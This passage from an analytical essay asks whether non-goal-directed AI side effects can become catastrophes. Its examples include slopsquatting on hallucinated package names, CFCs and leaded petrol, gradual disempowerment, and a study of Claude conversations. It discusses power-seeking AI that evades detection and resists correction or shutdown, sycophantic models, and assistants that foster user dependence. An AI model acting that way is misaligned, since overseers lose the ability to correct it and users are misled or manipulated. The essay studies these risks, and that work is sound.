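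Newer models still make this mistake. In the preprint *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, independent researcher Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist. The lowest rate was almost the same as the best model's in the 2024 study, 3.59%. An earlier version of the preprint reported higher rates, which fell by about a fifth after Churilov checked every name against the live registries. The models didn't search the web or the registries, and an assistant that can look packages up may do much better.

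Asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems, because the invented package names that models share come up much more often than the others. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the invented names each came from only one model, which suggests that another model would usually catch the mistake. But in Churilov's data, the 104 names that all five models invented made up about 42% of all mentions of nonexistent packages, even though they were fewer than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names.

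### How an error becomes a target

When an AI coding assistant invents a package name, it usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But almost anyone can publish a package, so an attacker could publish malicious software under that name. The next programmer who followed the same advice would install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

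The model's error rate stays the same when an attacker exploits an invented name, but each error does far more harm. The attacker searches for the weak point, so the model doesn't have to, and nothing in its training needs to have rewarded the name. The attacker benefits from the errors that averaging can't remove. A name that appears only once is of little use, but one that several companies' models keep repeating could reach all of their users.

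Shah's warning that a random failure can turn into adversarial optimization was about an AI system that acquires a harmful goal. Here the system doesn't change, and the harmful goal comes from a person. An attacker can also move to another name if a registry blocks the first, which undermines the premise that side effects don't adapt to correction.

The same could happen with any stable error in a widely used system. If a fraud filter always misses one type of claim, honest customers may never notice. A criminal who discovers the gap can exploit it at every bank that uses the filter.

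So far, there is limited evidence of attackers exploiting invented package names. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. He didn't inspect most of the others, and some people register such names to keep attackers from using them. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware that the registries removed.

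Churilov's list of the names that all five models invented became public by mistake, so he could compare those names with the unpublished ones as a further test. People later registered packages under about 1% of the names in each group. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study was so small that it could only have detected a rise from 1% to about 10% or more.

Defences are only partly effective. Djire and colleagues gave small open models information retrieved from a package registry, which reduced how often they invented package names in 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names while the model is writing. But Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking whether a package exists can't detect an attack that has already happened. Once someone publishes malware under an invented name, the package exists and passes the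 check.

### Is one system still better than many?

A shared system may be safer than separate ones. It may make fewer errors than the systems it replaces, and its owner can sometimes repair it everywhere at once.

Suppose ten hospitals each have their own computer system, which fails on one day in 100. A shared system would fail on one day in 1,000. Over 1,000 days, the hospitals would lose a total of 100 hospital-days of service with separate systems and ten with the shared one. If every lost hospital-day does the same harm, the shared system does a tenth as much harm.

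Suppose the region can cope with three hospitals being down at once but not with four. If the separate systems fail independently, four or more hospitals will be down on about one day in 500,000. The shared system will take down all ten on one day in 1,000, so it will leave the region unable to cope about 500 times as often.

But the separate systems are unlikely to be fully independent. If 5% of their failures come from a cause that disables all ten, as the β from the 27 programs would suggest, they will all fail together about once in 2,000 days, only half as often as with the shared system. With a β of 10%, the two arrangements are equally likely to leave the region without any hospital, and the shared one still loses far fewer days overall. Having many systems is therefore worthwhile only if they fail for different reasons.

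When a fault is easy to change, the ability to repair it for everyone at once is a strong argument for sharing a system. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that Obermeyer's team studied the health-care algorithm and found that changing what it predicted reduced the bias by 84%. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* says the team also worked with the developer on a solution. One developer can send a correction to all its customers, whereas 50 hospitals with their own cost-based algorithms would each have to find and fix the problem. Package registries have a similar advantage. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list of invented names, its rules already prevented outsiders from registering more than half of them, whichever assistant had suggested them.

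When decisions depend on a shared system, one repair can fix an error everywhere, but someone still has to decide to make the repair. In Robodebt, stopping averaging would have prevented new false debts across the whole country. According to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government didn't stop basing debts solely on averaged income until November 2019. The following year, it reduced to zero every debt it had based wholly or partly on averaging, but this couldn't undo the distress the debts had caused.

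The repair also has to reach the broken systems. CrowdStrike could quickly withdraw its faulty update, which had gone out through the same channel that normally delivers repairs, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay running long enough to receive a correction, so people had to fix them by hand. Companies can reduce this risk by sending each update to a small group of computers first, which slows the release but gives them a chance to notice problems.

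When separate systems give different results, the difference can also reveal an error before anyone knows the right answer. The railway signals in Gothenburg could turn red because a second program could produce a different result from the first. With a single shared system, an error may look normal because everyone gets the same result. However, two systems with the same fault will also give the same result, so the second should rely on different evidence where possible. A hospital checking a cost forecast would learn more from a count of its patients' chronic illnesses than from another company's cost forecast.

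## Can a side effect become a catastrophe before anyone corrects it?

Even a side effect that always pushes outcomes in the same direction and reaches millions of people may do limited harm if someone stops it in time. This is the safety argument's strongest remaining point, because a side effect involves no attempt to avoid detection or correction. When a hospital replaces a biased cost forecast, for example, the forecasting model does nothing to prevent it.

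Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to escape the people cleaning it. An AI system that sought power would try to defeat anyone who wanted to stop it, perhaps with more intelligence than they have. A system that doesn't seek power may still do a lot of harm, but the harm is easier to limit because the system isn't trying to gain more power and won't defend the power it has when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see how such harm could destroy humanity's long-term potential before people noticed and corrected it.

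He gave a rough 5% chance that power-seeking systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022. Both figures are personal estimates, and neither covers other kinds of failure. His distinction describes the systems convincingly, but his assumption about people is weaker, because they can fail to correct something even when it doesn't resist.

### Four steps to a correction

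To correct a side effect, people have to notice the harm, trace it to its cause, agree to act, and reverse the damage.

Harm is hardest to notice when it builds up slowly. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but the model's manner had changed abruptly. Harm is difficult to trace when it appears far from its source or could have several causes. Even when the facts are clear, people can fail to agree on a correction, because those it would burden are often not the ones suffering the harm. Australia's government kept using averaged incomes for about three years after Robodebt first drew heavy criticism. If the damage outlasts its cause, removing the cause won't reverse it.

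A single failed step prevents a full correction. If each of the four steps independently has a 90% chance of succeeding in time, all four will succeed only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

### Two inventions by the same engineer

In the 1920s, Thomas Midgley of General Motors helped invent leaded petrol, which poisoned children, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that later damaged the ozone layer. Neither harm made the product work better, so both were side effects, but their histories are very different.

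| | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Invention or first sale | 1928 | 1923 |
| Early warning | 1974 | 1924 |
| Governments begin to restrict use | 1970s | 1970s |
| Worldwide phase-out | 2010, with minor exceptions | 2021 |

CFCs replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable, and manufacturers valued them because they hardly react with anything. But this stability also lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The simplest version of the reaction has two stages:

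$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

People nearly missed the damage to the ozone layer. In 1985, British scientists using ground instruments in Antarctica reported that much of the ozone there was disappearing every spring. A NASA satellite had recorded the same loss, but the software that processed its data had flagged the readings as possible errors because they were so low. Researchers disagreed about the cause, and some blamed solar activity or air currents. In 1987, scientists flew instruments into the ozone hole and found high levels of a chlorine compound where ozone was low. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September, before scientists had fully analysed the results. The treaty initially required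 countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out.

Agreement was easier because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes. Richer countries also paid poorer ones to switch. Scientists kept monitoring the air, and in 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Since CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, scientists don't expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until around 2066.

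Early warnings about leaded petrol changed little. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 the petrol additive killed several workers who made it. Sales stopped in 1925, then resumed after an expert committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban. For decades afterwards, industry paid for most of the research on the additive's health effects. When the geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that people's bodies contained far more lead than was natural, industry-funded scientists disputed it.

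Lead was eventually removed from petrol partly as a side effect of smog rules. American cars needed catalytic converters to meet new rules in the 1970s, and lead ruined the converters, so these cars needed unleaded petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, as the use of lead in petrol fell, Americans' average blood lead level dropped by more than a third. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

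Lead can permanently damage children's brains, so the ban on leaded petrol came too late for those it had already harmed. Leaded petrol can reasonably be called a catastrophe because the harm was very large and irreversible, although it never threatened humanity's survival. The resistance to correcting it came from the companies that profited from it, not from the lead itself.

### Did anyone know?

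*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI partly by whether anyone intended them. The categories range from harms for which nobody in particular is responsible to harms from AI systems that criminals or states use as weapons. Between these, an AI system may have a bigger or worse effect than its makers expected, or its makers may knowingly let it do harm as a side effect of making money or gaining influence. Critch and Russell call the last case wilful indifference.

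By this classification, CFCs began as a product that turned out worse than expected. Leaded petrol was a case of wilful indifference, at least after its makers had strong evidence of the harm. The distinction matters for correction because a warning gives a company new information only if it doesn't already know about the harm.

A single label may not show a change like this over time or how many parties are involved. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore records intent separately from whether one agent or many cause the harm. It classifies a gradual loss of control to AI as unintentional, with many agents contributing.

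### How long do people have?

The ozone layer survived partly by luck. Paul Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture in chemistry that industry might have used compounds of bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. In that case, he said, the world could have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before anyone was prepared.

A simple model shows why speed matters so much. Suppose a harm doubles every D years and becomes irreversible at M times the level at which people first notice it. The time they have to correct it is

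$$D \log_2 M$$

If M is 1,000, people have about ten doublings in which to correct the harm before it becomes a catastrophe. If the harm doubles every ten years, they have a century, and a correction that took 13 years, the time between the CFC warning and the Montreal Protocol, would come soon enough. If it doubles every year, they have only ten years, and the same correction would come three years too late, even if the harm did nothing to resist it.

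Slow harms can also continue long after people understand them. Carlsmith uses climate change as a reason to doubt that early misbehaviour by power-seeking AI systems would lead people to fix them. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021. But climate change is itself a side effect, and carbon dioxide isn't a power-seeking agent, so the example also weakens his reassurance about AI systems that don't seek power.

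Another of Carlsmith's concerns is that as power-seeking systems become more capable, they may learn to misbehave only when nobody can catch them, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grows. This concern applies only to systems that are optimizing for something. He also gives examples of restraint, such as the decline of nuclear power in some countries after accidents, and argues that AI failures could similarly lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements.

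### Heat from a machine economy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI system could kill everyone without any hostility, as a by-product of its industry. Heat from its power stations and computers is one possible cause.

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an AI system's industry released another 12,200 terawatts from nuclear fuel, a tenth as much as the sunlight. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and its radiating temperature (about 255 kelvin) rises with the fourth root of the power it has to shed. The warming would be about

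$$255 \times (1.1^{1/4} - 1) \approx 6\ \text{degrees}$$

Feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air would probably add considerably more warming. Reaching 12,200 terawatts would take about 610 times today's energy use, or just over nine doublings. That would take more than 320 years at 2% growth a year, but just over nine years for an industry that doubled every year.

The heat would be a side effect, because warming the planet wouldn't help the system achieve its goal. But the system would have built the power stations to achieve that goal, and it would have a reason to stop people from closing them. People could shut the industry down if the system didn't resist, and the industry wouldn't produce enough heat to kill everyone if it hadn't grown so much. Most of the danger in this scenario therefore comes from optimization, which makes Yudkowsky and Soares's position closer to Carlsmith's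 than it first appears.

The online essay *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays* argues that power alone can turn a slight error into a catastrophe. It imagines an engineer who has to fire a very powerful beam from a cavern, through a narrow tunnel, at Jupiter. After tests at low power, the engineer can predict the beam's direction with 97% confidence. At full power, a slight error makes the beam graze the tunnel and destroys the Earth. An off switch doesn't help, because the engineer dies before learning of the misfire. The engineer also fires several beams at once, hoping their errors will cancel, but they don't cancel perfectly.

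Readers disputed this in the comments. One replied that an AI system with no will of its own would be incomparably safer, because people could proceed slowly and check its work. Another answered that at least 97% of deaths worldwide happen without anyone willing them. Causes without aims do kill most people, but those deaths are spread over time and humanity continues. The essayist concedes that the analogy doesn't prove anything. The analogy also assumes that no one can correct the problem in time, since the beam does all its damage before anyone can respond. An industry that takes nine years to overheat the planet would leave time to respond, unless something prevented people from using that time.

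Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that catastrophe doesn't require hostility, but that each stage leading to it needs its own evidence. To cause a catastrophe, a harmful process has to affect the real world, spread widely and overcome attempts to stop it. To be existential, it must also defeat people's efforts to survive and recover. Sienicki and Sienicki consider extinction especially hard to establish because people live in many places and conditions. By that standard, the overheated planet is only a scenario. The calculation shows that physics allows it, but not that anyone will build such a system or that it would withstand people's attempts to stop it.

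### Losing control one decision at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. In America, labour receives about 60% of GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so much of the economy consists of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less and have less reason to look after them. The paper treats states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent, because they already depend less on their citizens.

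In the milder version, people stay wealthy but lose influence over what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford basic necessities.

Competition could produce either outcome without anyone choosing it. Suppose companies that let AI systems make their investment decisions start with 10% of an industry's output and grow by 10% a year, while the others grow by 5%. The companies that delegate will have about 53% of the output after 50 years and about 92% after 100, even if no company ever changes its policy.

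In this example, competition selects for delegation, and the loss of human influence is a by-product. Similarly, the recommender used up resources needed for diversity because its objective rewarded only revenue and engagement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also describes control being lost as local decisions to delegate accumulate, many of them rational.

But competition may sometimes select for the loss of influence too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies building AI have an incentive to oppose some regulation to protect their future profits. If weaker public control increases those profits, the companies have a reason to defend it. The premise that nothing adapts to correction is then false, even though the AI systems themselves aren't resisting anyone.

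Gradual disempowerment would also be harder to correct than damage to the ozone layer, because it weakens the people who would have to correct it. CFCs didn't make governments less able to sign a treaty. Kulveit and colleagues expect that economic growth could hide the loss of influence for a long time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might give up authority before they detect the small losses of control that led to it.

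Agreeing on a response could become harder too. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), each decision that bypasses people weakens their institutions' ability to judge later decisions, until people can still vote but no longer have real power. And if employers no longer need workers, a strike won't help reverse the change.

Some remedies might make the problem worse. A government could protect citizens' incomes by taxing AI companies and distributing the money. But citizens would then rely on the government for income, and it would no longer need the tax revenue from their work.

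These are arguments about what could happen, not measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These figures would help people notice a decline in the human share, but people would also need evidence that the decline was making institutions serve them less well.

### Small harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes another way lesser harms could lead to catastrophe. Under her accumulative hypothesis, a series of disruptions gradually makes society less resilient, until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She contrasts this with a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system.

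Side effects that make society less resilient could raise the chance of a catastrophe even if they don't cause the shock that triggers it, such as an earthquake or a war. Suppose the chance of a shock larger than x is proportional to 1/x³. If society can absorb only half as large a shock as before, the chance of one that overwhelms it becomes eight times as high.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, false information has ruined public debate, and surveillance has weakened trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents, markets crash, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Many of these harms are deliberate, including the cyberattack and much of the false information, so the scenario doesn't show that side effects could cause a collapse on their own. They could still make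 a deliberate attack far more damaging.

She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered.

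### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh treat people as too passive. He says that both scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out the organised opposition that new technology often provokes. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička suggests that the workers AI threatens may be better at organising than those earlier groups, because many are highly skilled professionals.

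He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a uniform global loss of control less likely. These differences could help people notice side effects, since other countries could compare themselves with one that delegated less to AI. But Kulveit and colleagues expect military and economic rivalry to push countries towards the same choices.

Part of Jedlička's criticism is too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and says that society's ability to correct itself diminishes as disruptions accumulate. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but think AI-powered surveillance and security forces could make both ineffective. The historical evidence is inconclusive, because Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

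Resistance could also do harm. Jedlička's main proposal is that the expectation of advanced AI may cause severe social conflict before the technology arrives. His criticism makes it less plausible that people would lose power gradually without resisting, but it doesn't show that they would correct the problem peacefully or in time.

### What conversations with Claude show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the loss of control over individual decisions. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a conversation could give someone false beliefs, replace their values with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

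Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But Claude sometimes wrote whole series of romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word, and some users later regretted sending messages it had drafted. The study mostly measures potential harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did afterwards. It can't show whether society as a whole is losing control.

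In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

A company that relied on user approval to find problems might also miss this side effect. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so the company could mistake those conversations for successes. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, software that developers use to score an assistant's answers during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user. Developers who trained an assistant on such scores could turn users' dependence from a side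 effect into something they were selecting for.
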